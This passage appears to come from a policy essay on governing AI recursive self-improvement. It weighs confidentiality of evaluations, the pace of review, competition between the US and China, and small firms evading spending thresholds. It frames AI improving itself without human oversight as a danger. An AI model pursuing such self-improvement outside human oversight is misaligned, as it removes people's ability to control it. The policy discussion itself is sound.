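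Openness can also conflict with safety. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern if faster automation is itself the danger. Evaluators could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only their conclusions. The public would then have to trust the regulator as well as the evaluators.

Another criticism is that the design is too slow. METR's study took eleven weeks. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 60% in that time. Evaluators based permanently inside companies could update their findings more quickly, but a detailed review might still describe a model that researchers had already replaced. These critics tend to prefer a pause that starts automatically at a set threshold and ends only when a review is complete.

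Competition is a further difficulty, because a company or country that stops alone may fall behind one that doesn't. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) when another party faces the same choice, and argues that we lack even a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes. A threshold that applies to every large developer in a country reduces competitive pressure only within that country, which is why IFP wants the United States and China to develop joint guidelines and ways to verify them. Kaplan thinks the industry must avoid RSI without human oversight because researchers are so uncertain about alignment.

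Finally, the first filter could miss small companies. If AI can do most of the work of a large research staff, a company with modest spending and a model distilled from someone else's may eventually be able to run the same loop. Lowering the spending threshold would also cover many harmless firms. A power to designate individual companies, like the European Commission's power to designate models, would be more precise, but officials would have to know about a company before they could designate it. Whistleblowers and cloud providers might tell them about some, though a company that ran open-weight models on its own chips could be very hard to find.
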